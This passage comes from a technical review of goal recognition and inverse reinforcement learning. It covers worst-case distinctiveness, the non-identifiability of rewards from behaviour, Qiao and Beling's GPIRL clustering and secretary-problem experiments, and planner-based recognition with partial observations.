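All these guarantees fail if agents take detours. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) extends the measure to agents that may exceed the shortest path by up to a fixed number of steps, either through carelessness or to hide where they are going. If agents may take two extra steps, the airport's measure rises from four to six. The single barrier no longer helps, and it takes three to bring the measure to zero.

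The same allowance raises the measure on the two-goal grid from five to seven, because an agent can go up, take five steps right and come back down to A, and still have time to reach B within twelve steps. Forbidding the five upward moves now lowers the measure only from seven to six, because after one step up and five right the agent is at (5,1) and can still reach either goal within the allowance.

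Missing sensors have a similar effect. If some squares in the airport have no sensor, a passenger can walk four steps up and a fifth to the side without the observer learning which way they turned. Keren and colleagues prove that better sensors never increase the worst-case distinctiveness, so its value under full observation is a lower limit for any observer who sees less.

Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017), in *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems*, proposed a new definition of worst-case distinctiveness for actions with random outcomes. They found that the first definition did not match the intended meaning, which is the maximum expected number of actions an agent can take before revealing its goal. Some designers instead want to hide an agent's goal, and *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) also covers changes that keep it private for as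 long as possible.

### Rewards that fit an optimal policy

Suppose now that the observer knows the agent's entire policy, including what it would do in states it has never visited. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Call the agent's choice in each state $a_1$, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action $a$. A list of state rewards $R$ fits the policy if and only if, for every other action $a$ and in every state,

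$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The expression $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the sum $R + \gamma P_{a_1} R + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 R + \dots$, which gives the value of each state if the agent follows its policy. The condition therefore requires the agent's chosen action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. The reward in the current state cancels because the agent receives it whichever action it takes.

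If $R$ is zero everywhere, every state has value zero and the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, so zero reward fits every policy. Any constant reward also fits every policy, because all states then have the same value and the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

Even after constant rewards are ruled out, far too many rewards still fit the agent's behaviour. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) sorts problems into three classes. In the first, no nonzero reward fits, though this class is actually empty because a nonzero constant reward always fits. In the second, some nonzero rewards fit, but they always leave another action tied with the agent's choice. In the third, infinitely many rewards fit, and at least one makes the agent's policy strictly best. The third class has infinitely many solutions because, when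 the agent's choice is better than every alternative by some margin, the observer can slightly alter the reward of any state without changing what is optimal.

Ng and Russell added two preferences for picking one reward from this set, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains. The reward should make the agent's action much better than the next best action, and its values should be small, and nonzero in only a few states. These preferences let a program choose a reward, but they provide no evidence that the agent has that reward. Similarly, Komanduru and Honorio guarantee that, given enough data about how actions change the state, their method finds a reward under which the observed policy is optimal, but they don't guarantee that it is the agent's own reward.

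### Which ambiguities more steps remove

On the grid, observing more steps shows whether the goal is A or B once the agent does something that only one of them explains. Observing more steps does not help when the same actions are best under two reward functions everywhere the agent goes.

Suppose the agent can also stand still, and receives a reward for every step it spends at A or B. With $\gamma = 0.95$, it walks to A and stays there for good. This is optimal if the reward is 1 at A and 0 at B, and also if it is 1 at A and 1.2 at B. In the second case, once the agent is at A, staying is worth 20, while leaving for B is worth $1 + 0.95^5 \times 1.2 \times 20$, or about 19.6. Leaving is worth less because the walk delays the higher reward at B.

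Watching the agent for another thousand steps at A would not help the observer distinguish these two reward functions, but seeing it start somewhere else would. If placed at (5,4), next to B, the agent with no reward at B would walk away from B, while the other agent would walk to it. Until the observer saw the agent start somewhere else, Ng and Russell's preference for few rewarded states would favour the explanation with no reward at B, whichever reward function the agent had.

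Some differences between reward functions never affect an optimal agent's behaviour. Doubling all rewards, or adding 5 to each, changes neither its choices nor its preferences between outcomes, so this ambiguity is harmless. For a noisily rational agent, doubling the rewards makes choices more consistent, but halving the reliability parameter $\beta$ cancels the effect. The observer therefore can't tell whether an agent wants something strongly and chooses carelessly, or wants it half as much and chooses twice as reliably.

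States the agent never visits cause another problem. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) gave a program 20 walks across a six-by-six grid, half by an agent that liked grass and half by one that liked rocks. The program had to infer which squares were forbidden. It correctly marked the water that both agents avoided, but it also marked ordinary squares that neither had happened to cross. A short trajectory leaves most squares unvisited, so an observer who assumes the agent is avoiding every unvisited square will often make this mistake.

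Noisy choices reveal some information that optimal ones do not. If an agent takes one action nine times as often as another, the observer learns how much better the first one is, in units set by $\beta$. Within a single environment, this still leaves one unknown number per state, because relative frequencies reveal only the differences between action values, not their overall level. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine these numbers, and therefore the reward up to a constant. A few steps observed in one environment do not provide either kind of variation. The result also requires the agent to follow the assumed model of noisy choice and the observer to know the policy in each case.

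### An unknown habit

On the two-goal grid, the probability of 8/9 for A after three steps right depended on assuming that B-bound agents choose evenly between right and up. Let $h$ be the probability that a B-bound agent goes right when both moves are on a shortest path. Starting from even odds, $n$ steps right (up to five) give

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + h^n}$$

With $h = 1/2$ and $n = 3$, the probability is 8/9. If B-bound agents habitually go right first, $h = 1$ and the probability stays at 1/2.

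An observer who does not know $h$ can average over its possible values. If half of B-bound agents always go right first and the other half choose between right and up with equal probability at each step, the probability of A is 0.64 after three steps right, and further steps right can never raise it above 2/3. If every value of $h$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability after three steps is 4/5. Past walks to known goals would narrow the range of $h$, but the present walk won't narrow it until the agent either stops at A or moves up.

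Habits also change the worst-case distinctiveness if the observer knows them. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) computes the measure for a particular type of agent by counting the opening actions that are the same for every goal. On the grid, this gives five for agents that go right first and zero for agents that go up first. Keren and colleagues' original measure takes the worst case over all shortest paths, so it needs no assumption about which one an agent prefers. Redesigning the environment can therefore make up for not knowing an agent's habits. With the five upward moves forbidden, the first step identifies any optimal agent's goal, whatever $h$ was before.

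An agent that always takes the bottom row might be following a routine, or it might enjoy the bottom row. The first explanation attributes the behaviour to how the agent plans and the second to what it wants, so calling the behaviour a habit means choosing the first.

### Goals and flaws in planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem in general. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. A planner is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the agent if $p(R)$ is the agent's actual policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows that policy perfectly, so further observation cannot help.

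Their first result is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. This is easy to prove, because one possible planner produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. Without a limit on planners, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. The table gives five pairs of planner and reward function that all fit an agent that walks right to A and stays there.

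| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Maximises total reward | 1 at A, 0 elsewhere |
| Minimises total reward | −1 at A, 0 elsewhere |
| Always follows the observed policy | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent would take, 0 for others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the agent would take, 0 for others |

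Most people would pick the first row because it seems simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether a general preference for simplicity supports that choice. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and argued as follows:

1. Running any fitting planner on its reward function produces the agent's policy. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
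2. A program can build each of the last three pairs from the policy with a few extra instructions. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any fitting pair can be.
3. A program can turn any fitting pair into its opposite by reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner reverse it back. The opposite pair produces the same policy and is about equally simple.

A preference for simplicity therefore does not reliably distinguish an agent that wants to be at A from one that hates A and plans backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person's goals and biases would be more complex than the three degenerate pairs. A full account would have to include, for example, the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They present this claim about complexity as a conjecture because nobody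 has a formal definition of a reasonable account.

The proved results are also inexact, because "about as simple" means within a constant that depends on the programming language. A common simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit of program, so a ten-bit difference would make one pair about a thousand times as likely as another. However, the argument gives no reason to expect such a difference to favour the true goal.

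In goal recognition, the list of candidate goals removes some of these pairs. An observer who considers only "wants A" and "wants B" has excluded agents that hate A. But the first result still applies, because if planners can be arbitrarily bad, an agent that walks straight to B and stays there might want A. The observer can infer a goal only by assuming that the agent is at least somewhat good at pursuing it.

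### Weaker assumptions about rationality

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring goals from behaviour. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is acting irrationally. Simplicity alone can't explain this agreement, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share other, "normative" assumptions. They hope that a few weak assumptions of this kind, combined with data, will be enough.

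On the two-goal grid, an observer can sometimes identify the goal by assuming only that the agent takes some shortest path. A step up then proves that the goal is B, while steps right prove nothing before the sixth step. If the observer allows detours of two steps, one step up no longer proves anything. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that models particular flaws, inferring preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. This approach depends on the agent's real flaws being among those in the model.

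Another common suggestion is to observe the agent in several environments. This works well against ambiguity in the reward, as the agent placed next to B showed, but it can't separate a goal from its opposite. An agent that hates A and plans to minimise its reward walks to A from every starting point on every map. The planner that ignores rewards can also produce this behaviour if its fixed policy covers all the maps. The shortest way to write that policy may well include a search for a route to A, in which case the goal would still be part of the explanation, but in the planner instead of the reward function.

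A third approach asks for a number: how far from optimal could the agent be? Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, collect behaviour from several imperfect agents that share a true reward function. Each agent comes with a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much reward it loses compared with the best possible behaviour. They describe the behaviour of agent $k$ by its occupancy measure $d_k$, the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action. A reward function $r$ fits that agent if

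$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d - r \cdot d_k \le \epsilon_k$$

where the maximum covers every occupancy measure that some policy could produce. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. The feasible reward set contains the reward functions that satisfy this condition for all the agents at once.

For example, suppose agents can choose at every step between shade, a shop and a bench. One agent always picks the shade, with a declared limit of 0.2 on how much reward it loses compared with the best option. Rewards of 0.3 for shade, 0.5 for the shop and 0.2 for the bench fit this agent, since it loses exactly 0.2. A second agent with the same limit always picks the bench. It would lose 0.3 under those rewards, so the two agents' behaviour together rules out this reward function, under which neither is optimal.

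Adding an agent either shrinks the feasible set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new agent spends a share $\alpha$ of its time on state-action pairs that no earlier agent visited, and its declared limit is below $\alpha$ divided by the number of pairs already visited. With 20 pairs already visited and $\alpha = 0.4$, the limit would have to be below 0.02. They also show that the truly optimal behaviour can be optimal, or nearly so, under every remaining reward, even when no agent came close to it. This happens when every seriously wrong reward would make some agent look worse than its declared limit allows.

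These results do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the declared limits are assumptions about rationality that cannot be inferred from behaviour. If a limit is too low, the true reward may be excluded. A constant reward also remains in the set, because no agent loses anything under it, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose a useful reward. Short trajectories add another difficulty, because an occupancy measure, like a feature expectation, covers the agent's whole future. An observer who widened the limits to allow for the unseen part could rule out very few rewards.

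### Preferences and beliefs

Even a perfectly rational agent acts on its own beliefs, which the observer may not know. Suppose someone takes a detour of two extra steps to avoid an icy path. They might think the chance of falling is 10% and a fall is as bad as 30 extra steps, or that the chance is 50% and a fall is as bad as 6. The expected harm from the ice equals 3 extra steps in both cases, so they would take the detour in either. An observer can infer that the probability of a fall multiplied by its harm is more than 2 steps, but not how large either one is.

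The observer can tell the two apart if it knows the agent's belief about another choice. If both people believe the chance of falling on a second icy path is 20%, the first expects to lose 6 steps there and takes a two-step detour, while the second expects to lose 1.2 steps and crosses the ice. The same problem occurs in economics. Rawat and Rust describe how economists model people who maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the results of their actions.

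Economists have another explanation for choices that look random. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, the agent always makes the best choice, but uses information the observer doesn't have. A walker who turns right for no apparent reason may have seen roadworks ahead. On this view, a low $\beta$ can reflect how little the observer knows about the agent's situation, even when the agent makes no mistakes.

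## Simulated agents watched for six steps, and agents that follow rules of thumb

An observer who can't determine an agent's reward function may still be able to tell which group the agent belongs to. *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior* (Qiao and Beling, 2013) tested this in two simulations. In one, agents crossed a grid and the observer saw only six steps at a time. In the other, agents hired a secretary by rules of thumb, most of which the observer's model could not represent. The idea goes back to Qiao's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Approaches to Epistemic Learning with Application to Decision Strategy Recognition*, which proposed using an inferred reward function as a signature for an agent.

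### Four descriptions of the grid agents

The grid is 10 by 10 squares, and an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Its choice takes effect with probability 0.65. With probability 0.15 the agent stays where it is whatever it chose, and with probability 0.2 it moves in a random direction. An agent that chooses to go right moves right with probability 0.7, because a quarter of the random moves also go right.

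Qiao and Beling started from two policies and made 200 agents from each by adding random noise. One group might, for example, like routes near the border for the scenery, while the other goes through the centre to avoid traffic. Every trajectory starts from the same square and lasts six steps. The observer has between 4 and 200 trajectories for each agent and knows which agent produced which. Qiao and Beling compared four ways of turning these into a list of numbers for each agent:

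- Feature expectation (FE) adds up the discounted features of the states in each trajectory and averages over the trajectories.
- Feature trajectory (FT) writes each trajectory as $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots$, with every state and action represented by a number. It then rescales these lists and averages them.
- PROJ infers reward weights with Abbeel and Ng's projection method.
- GPIRL, short for Gaussian-process inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward for each action in each state.

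The K-means algorithm then sorted the 400 agents into two clusters, placing each agent in the cluster whose average was nearest. Qiao and Beling scored the clusters by normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the true groups and 1 when they match exactly. The scores are averages over 100 repetitions.

| Trajectories per agent | FE | FT | PROJ | GPIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
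| 4 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 0.011 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.017 | 0.775 |
| 20 | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.811 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.812 |
| 40 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.812 |
| 60 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.815 |
| 80 | 0.044 | 0.108 | 0.042 | 0.810 |
| 100 | 0.043 | 0.128 | 0.048 | 0.815 |
| 200 | 0.050 | 0.165 | 0.050 | 0.815 |

If the two clusters are equally large, an NMI of 0.815 means that about 97% of agents are in the right cluster, and an NMI of 0.05 means about 63% are, compared with 50% for guessing. With 4 trajectories, all four descriptions are nearly useless. GPIRL improves abruptly between 8 and 16 trajectories and hardly changes after 20.

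Qiao and Beling also compared the descriptions using four standard classifiers in place of K-means, trained on labelled examples from the two groups. They added a fifth description, maximum likelihood IRL, which assumes that agents choose rationally but with some noise, and finds the reward weights that make the observed actions most probable. They report that the classifiers again did better with inferred rewards than with FE or FT, particularly when there were few trajectories.

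### How GPIRL turns choices into rewards

Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, explain the method in full. For each agent, the program works as follows:

1. It pools the agent's trajectories and lists the actions that the agent took in each square.
2. It turns each list into preferences. If the agent only ever went right from a square, going right must have a higher action value there than each of the other four actions. If the agent went right on one visit and up on another, both must beat the remaining three, and the program treats the two as equally good.
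3. It proposes a reward for every action in every observed square and computes the action values that follow.
4. It adjusts the rewards until the action values fit the preferences as well as possible without the rewards varying too sharply from square to square.

The transition model comes in when the program computes the action values:

$$Q(s,a) = r_a(s) + \gamma\, \hat{P}_{a}(s)\,(I - \gamma \hat{P}_{*})^{-1} r_{*}$$

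Here $r_a(s)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in square $s$, and $\hat P_a(s)$ gives the probability that the action leads to each square. $\hat P_*$ and $r_*$ are the transition probabilities and rewards when the agent does in every square what the observer saw it do there. The inverse matrix is the same infinite sum that appeared in Ng and Russell's condition, so the formula extends the agent's observed choices indefinitely. One trajectory might show what the agent does along the usual route, and another might show what it does two squares away, after a random move knocked it off course. Together they form a partial policy that the program can run for much longer than six steps.

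This extrapolation of the future is limited because the matrices in the 2012 formula cover only the squares that the observer has seen. A goal outside that area can't receive its own reward, so the program has to attribute the agent's choices to rewards on nearer squares or on the actions themselves.

The preferences don't have to hold exactly. If the agent chose action $u$ over action $v$, the program gives that choice the probability

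$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q(s,u) - Q(s,v)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures how noisy the agent's choices are. The probability is 0.5 if the two actions have equal value, 0.76 if $u$ is better by $\sigma$, and 0.92 if it is better by $2\sigma$. This amounts to adding random noise to the value of each action, as in the random-utility models mentioned earlier.

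What keeps the rewards smooth is the Gaussian process, a prior under which the rewards for the same action in nearby squares are likely to be similar. Their covariance is

$$k(s,s') = e^{-\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert s-s'\rVert^2}$$

plus a small term for noise. (The minus sign is missing from the printed formula, but Qiao and Beling describe a covariance that falls with distance.) With $\kappa = 1$ and distance measured in squares, the covariance is 0.61 for neighbouring squares, 0.14 for squares two apart and 0.01 for squares three apart. A choice in one square is therefore also evidence about the squares around it, including ones that the agent never visited.

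Putting the parts together, the program minimises

$$\frac12 \sum_a r_a^{\top} K_a^{-1} r_a \;+\; \frac12 \sum_{\text{ties}} \big(Q(s,u)-Q(s,v)\big)^2 \;-\; \sum_{\text{preferences}} \ln \Phi(\cdot)$$

where the matrix $K_a$ contains the covariances for action $a$. The problem is convex, so the program can't get stuck in a poor local solution. It alternates between solving for the rewards and tuning $\kappa$ and the noise levels.

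Qiao and Beling first used GPIRL to train apprentices. They inferred a reward from between 5 and 100 demonstrations on a grid, trained a program on it, and tested the program on 1,000 new grid problems with random starting squares. It reached the teacher's goal more often than a program trained with Ng and Russell's linear method, especially with few demonstrations. In another test, a simulated car too weak to drive straight out of a valley had to reverse up one slope to gain speed for the other. They gave GPIRL the correct behaviour in only half of the car's possible states, and the Gaussian process filled in the rest well enough for the car to escape about as fast as with the true reward.

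These tests are better evidence than the clustering scores that GPIRL can locate a goal, although Qiao and Beling did not limit the demonstrations to six steps. But GPIRL probably also assigns rewards to squares other than the goal. On a 30 by 30 grid, a learning program needed 35 seconds to find a good policy from GPIRL's rewards and 75 seconds from the linear method's. Qiao and Beling suspect that GPIRL gives the learner extra feedback along the way. If so, an observer who assumes the agent is heading for the square with the highest reward could be wrong, as with MacGlashan and Littman's short-horizon planner.

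### Why the other three did badly

FT loses most of its information when it averages. Suppose up is action 1, right is action 2 and down is action 3. An agent that goes up half the time and down half the time has an average action of 2, and so does an agent that always goes right. Averaging the numbers of the squares causes the same problem. The average of squares 12 and 32 is square 22, which the agent may never have entered. As noted earlier, a single ordered list of states and actions includes everything in a feature expectation, but an average of such lists doesn't.

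PROJ depends on FE by construction, because it takes only the estimated feature expectation from the trajectories. Two agents with the same six-step averages therefore get the same reward function, whatever they chose in each square. The scores of FE and PROJ never differ by more than 0.01 in the table. Unlike FE, PROJ also has to search for a policy that matches the estimate, and with short trajectories no policy can. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and one feature per square, the feature expectation of any complete policy adds up to 20, while a six-step estimate adds up to 5.3.

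Qiao and Beling explain FE's low score by saying that six steps are too few to approximate the agent's long-term goal. This truncation error can't be the whole explanation, because truncated summaries can still differ between groups. Scattered starting points don't explain the score if every trajectory starts from the same square. Sampling error doesn't explain it either, since going from 16 trajectories to 200 raises the score only from 0.018 to 0.050.

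The size of the gap is surprising. Suppose that in the starting square one group goes right and the other goes up. Over 200 trajectories, an agent from the first group would step right about 140 times and an agent from the second about 10 times. Any feature that distinguishes the squares they step into would separate the groups easily. FE probably had such features. Qiao and Beling tried compressing its list to 90 dimensions, which makes sense only if the list was longer than that, and the grid has 100 squares. The compression made no significant difference. If the two policies agree in every square that agents reach within six steps, GPIRL would have had no difference in behaviour to use.

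Both facts may be explained by policies that agree along the usual route but differ in squares that agents reach only occasionally, after a few random moves. A rarely visited square adds very little to a feature expectation, but it counts as much as any other in GPIRL, which draws up one set of preferences per square and records which actions the agent took there, without counting how often. This would also explain why GPIRL needs about 16 trajectories, enough for most agents to have strayed into the relevant squares, and why it gains almost nothing from further visits. Qiao and Beling don't report which squares the agents visited, so this is a guess.

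### Many short trajectories are not a short observation

The observer in this experiment sees several six-step trajectories from the same agent, so the results don't show that six steps are enough. With 16 trajectories, the observer has seen 96 decisions. With 4, it has seen 24, and GPIRL does no better than FE. Qiao and Beling did not test a single six-step trajectory, which would provide a quarter of the evidence in the table's weakest row.

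They didn't vary the length of the trajectories either. They remark that the problem becomes easy once trajectories are long enough for agents to reach their destinations, but all the reported grid scores are for six steps. The experiment therefore can't show how many extra trajectories would make up for halving their length. On the two-goal grid from earlier, twice as many would be enough, as long as the agent keeps going right. Here it would probably take more than twice as many, since an agent that starts from the same square every time needs several steps to get anywhere informative.

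### What the two clusters correspond to

In a preprint of the work, Qiao and Beling start from two reward functions, add random noise to give each agent its own reward function, and let every agent act optimally for it. In the published version, they instead start from two policies and add noise to the agents' choice of actions. The tables of NMI scores in the two versions are nonetheless identical to four decimal places.

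The two set-ups could overlap, since each policy might be optimal for one of the two reward functions. But noise affects them differently. A small change to a reward function often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whereas noise in the choice of actions directly changes behaviour, so at least one of the descriptions is incomplete.

If the groups have different reward functions, the score of 0.81 measures how well GPIRL separates agents with different goals. If they have different policies, it measures how well GPIRL separates agents that act differently. Qiao and Beling point out in the published version that such agents may share a goal, such as arriving as quickly as possible. The description of the six steps also changed, from too few "to infer the goal directly" in the preprint to too few "to differentiate behavior directly" in the published version.

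Under either description, the output is two unnamed clusters. The observer has no list of candidate goals and learns only which agents belong together. To identify the goal of the agents in a cluster, it would have to interpret the reward functions or have labelled examples. It also starts with the number of groups (two) and the exact transition probabilities, which FE and FT don't use. The probabilities are the same for both groups, so they can't identify a group by themselves, but they help the program interpret the agents' choices.

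It is also unclear how much the reward function contributes. GPIRL has a separate reward for every action in every square, so it can fit an agent simply by rewarding whatever the agent does, like one of the degenerate explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would remove the term for the future, and the inferred rewards would then be a smoothed record of which actions the agent chose where. Running the experiment that way would have shown how much the transition model adds. A table of each agent's usual action in each square would have been another useful comparison, because neither FE nor FT keeps that information. Without these controls, the experiment shows that GPIRL beats two crude summaries of behaviour, but not that rewards are a better basis for recognition than behaviour.

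More recently, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the order and group trajectories by behaviour before inferring any reward. They train a neural network to summarise each trajectory of states and actions as a list of numbers. Training brings the summaries of two slightly altered versions of the same trajectory closer together, brings the summaries of segments closer to that of the whole trajectory, and moves the summaries of different trajectories apart. The program then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours, finds clusters in the network of links, and infers one reward function per cluster.

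Mone and colleagues compared this with Ess-InfoGAIL, a method that learns groups and rewards together and needs the number of groups as an input. They set that number to 3, 6 and 12, which did not always match the true number, and report better clusters and better rewards for their own method. They did not compare their method with GPIRL, so the two results don't conflict. FT's poor scores don't rule out direct descriptions of behaviour in general, because a learned summary can keep the order of events and the pairing of states with actions, both of which FT loses by averaging.

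### Three rules for hiring a secretary

The grid agents all follow policies that the observer's MDP can represent, but the agents in Qiao and Beling's other experiment need not. That experiment uses the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. The employer wants to hire the best applicant but knows only how each one ranks against those already seen. An employer who rejects everyone else has to take the last applicant.

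An applicant who is the best so far is known as a candidate (no relation to candidate goals). Earlier studies found that people's hiring decisions look like mixtures of three rules based on candidates. Qiao and Beling couldn't get the raw records of those decisions, so they simulated agents that each follow one rule:

- The cutoff rule rejects the first $h-1$ applicants and accepts the next candidate.
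- The successive non-candidate rule accepts the first candidate who comes after at least $k$ non-candidates in a row.
- The candidate counting rule lets $\ell$ candidates go by and accepts the next one.

For example, suppose that of ten applicants, those in places 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9 are candidates. An agent using the cutoff rule with $h = 4$ hires the applicant in place 4. An agent using the successive non-candidate rule with $k = 2$ hires the applicant in place 7, because places 5 and 6 are the first two non-candidates in a row. An agent using the candidate counting rule with $\ell = 4$ hires the applicant in place 9. Only the cutoff rule can be optimal, and only with the right $h$. With many applicants, the best cutoff comes after about 37% of them, and an agent using it hires the best applicant about 37% of the time.

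Qiao and Beling deliberately gave the observer an overly simple model. Its only states are the places where a candidate can appear, and its only actions are accepting and rejecting. After a rejection in place $i$, the next candidate appears in place $j$ with probability $i/(j(j-1))$. The model doesn't record how many candidates came before or how long ago the last one appeared. An agent that counts four candidates accepts a candidate in place 9 if four others have gone by, but rejects the same candidate if only two have. In the observer's model these are opposite actions in the same state, so no fixed choice for that state can represent the rule. The same problem affects the successive non-candidate rule. An MDP that represented all three rules would need exponentially more states.

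When equal numbers of agents followed each rule, every method classified all the agents by rule correctly. Qiao and Beling then tried the harder task of distinguishing agents that follow the same rule with different settings. For each rule they simulated 300 agents, 100 for each of three values of $h$, $k$ or $\ell$, with some random variation between individuals. In the table, "direct" means action features computed from the recorded decisions, and "reward" means rewards inferred by Bayesian IRL.

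| Trajectories per agent | Cutoff: direct | Cutoff: reward | Non-candidate: direct | Non-candidate: reward | Counting: direct | Counting: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.056 | 0.550 | 0.055 | 0.133 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| 11 | 0.385 | 0.689 | 0.292 | 0.719 | 0.184 | 0.497 |
| 21 | 0.602 | 0.790 | 0.431 | 0.818 | 0.281 | 0.518 |
| 41 | 0.836 | 0.968 | 0.568 | 0.922 | 0.452 | 0.653 |
| 61 | 0.910 | 0.991 | 0.598 | 0.952 | 0.549 | 0.651 |
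| 81 | 0.953 | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.972 | 0.671 | 0.656 |
| 91 | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.649 | 0.986 | 0.688 | 0.654 |

For comparison, an algorithm that picked out one of the three groups perfectly and mixed up the other two at random would score 0.58. Rewards score close to 0.58 for the cutoff rule after a single trajectory, while the direct description scores 0.06. Qiao and Beling don't give the settings they compared, so it is hard to say how similar the groups were.

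Here, a trajectory is one hiring process, which ends when the agent accepts someone. The observer has few trajectories but sees each one to the end. This may be why Qiao and Beling could also use PROJ in this problem to classify agents as following the cutoff rule or deciding at random. They show the result only as a plot.

One complete trajectory can be informative if the observer's model connects neighbouring places. Suppose two agents both use a cutoff of 30. One meets candidates in places 1, 3, 12 and 34, the other meets them in places 1, 2, 7, 20 and 41, and each accepts its last candidate. With one feature per place, their direct descriptions share only place 1. If the program smooths rewards across neighbouring places, as GPIRL does, it represents both agents as rejecting early candidates and accepting later ones. The direct description's score catches up as more trajectories gradually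 cover the missing places.

### When the wrong model still works, and when it stops

The observer's model can't represent the successive non-candidate rule, yet rewards still identify the rule's settings almost perfectly with 91 trajectories. For the candidate counting rule, rewards stop improving at about 0.65 after 41 trajectories, and the direct description overtakes them at 81. A wrong model therefore doesn't by itself prevent recognition, which seems to depend on whether the model leaves out the information that distinguishes the groups.

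The model keeps track of place. An agent that waits for $k$ non-candidates in a row can't hire anyone in the first $k+1$ places, so the places where it accepts and rejects are a fairly good guide to $k$. Places are a poor guide to $\ell$ because the gaps between candidates vary so much. By the transition formula, if there are enough applicants, the next candidate after one in place 10 comes later than place 20 with probability 1/2, and later than place 40 with probability 1/4. The place of the fifth candidate varies widely between hiring processes, and the ranges for different values of $\ell$ overlap.

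A much simpler summary, the number of entries in a trajectory, would have worked better. An agent with $\ell = 4$ rejects four candidates and accepts the fifth, so its trajectory has exactly five entries unless it runs out of candidates. One trajectory is therefore nearly enough to determine $\ell$. The direct description includes this count but spreads it over many features that mostly reflect the random places of the candidates, which is probably why it takes so many trajectories to detect. The inferred rewards can't recover the count, because the model treats each candidate as if the earlier ones had never appeared.

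None of the inferred rewards plausibly describes what these agents want, because all three kinds of agent are trying to hire the best applicant and differ only in how they do it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) summarises later theoretical work by Skalse and Abate, who showed that assuming the wrong model of how an agent chooses almost always leads to an incorrect reward function. If the observer assumes noisily rational choice, then even with unlimited data it is sure to find the right optimal policies only for agents that take the best action more often than any other. The summary also includes the result that, when actions can vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

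Such errors can be harmless when the observer only wants to group agents, but they matter for prediction. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates agents with limited attention driving among patches of ice and traffic cones. It fits an ordinary IRL model, which assumes that the agent takes everything into account, to 100 trajectories by adjusting the rewards, the reliability of the agents' choices, a rate of random actions and the discount factor. The original agents visited two patches of ice between the cones about equally often, but agents following the best-fitting model visited the first and largely avoided the second. An observer might still use the fitted rewards to recognise other agents with the same limits on attention, but would often be wrong about where they would drive.

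## Benchmark tests of planner-based recognition with most actions hidden

Planner-based recognition starts from a list of goals the agent might have, which Qiao and Beling's observer lacked when sorting agents into groups. Researchers have tested this approach on thousands of problems, many with only a tenth of the agent's actions shown.

### Comparing plans with and without the observations

The idea behind Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method is that an action is evidence for a goal if avoiding it would make the goal more expensive to reach. For each candidate goal, a planning program solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that reaches the goal and includes the observed actions in order, at cost $c_O$, and the cheapest plan that reaches the goal without including that sequence, at cost $c_{\bar O}$. An ordinary planner can do both. Ramírez and Geffner add a marker to the model for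 each observed action, which switches on when the agent takes that action after the ones before it. The planner then has to finish with the last marker on in one problem and off in the other. The two costs give the likelihood

$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta (c_O - c_{\bar O})}}$$

and the observer combines it with the prior by Bayes' rule, as before.

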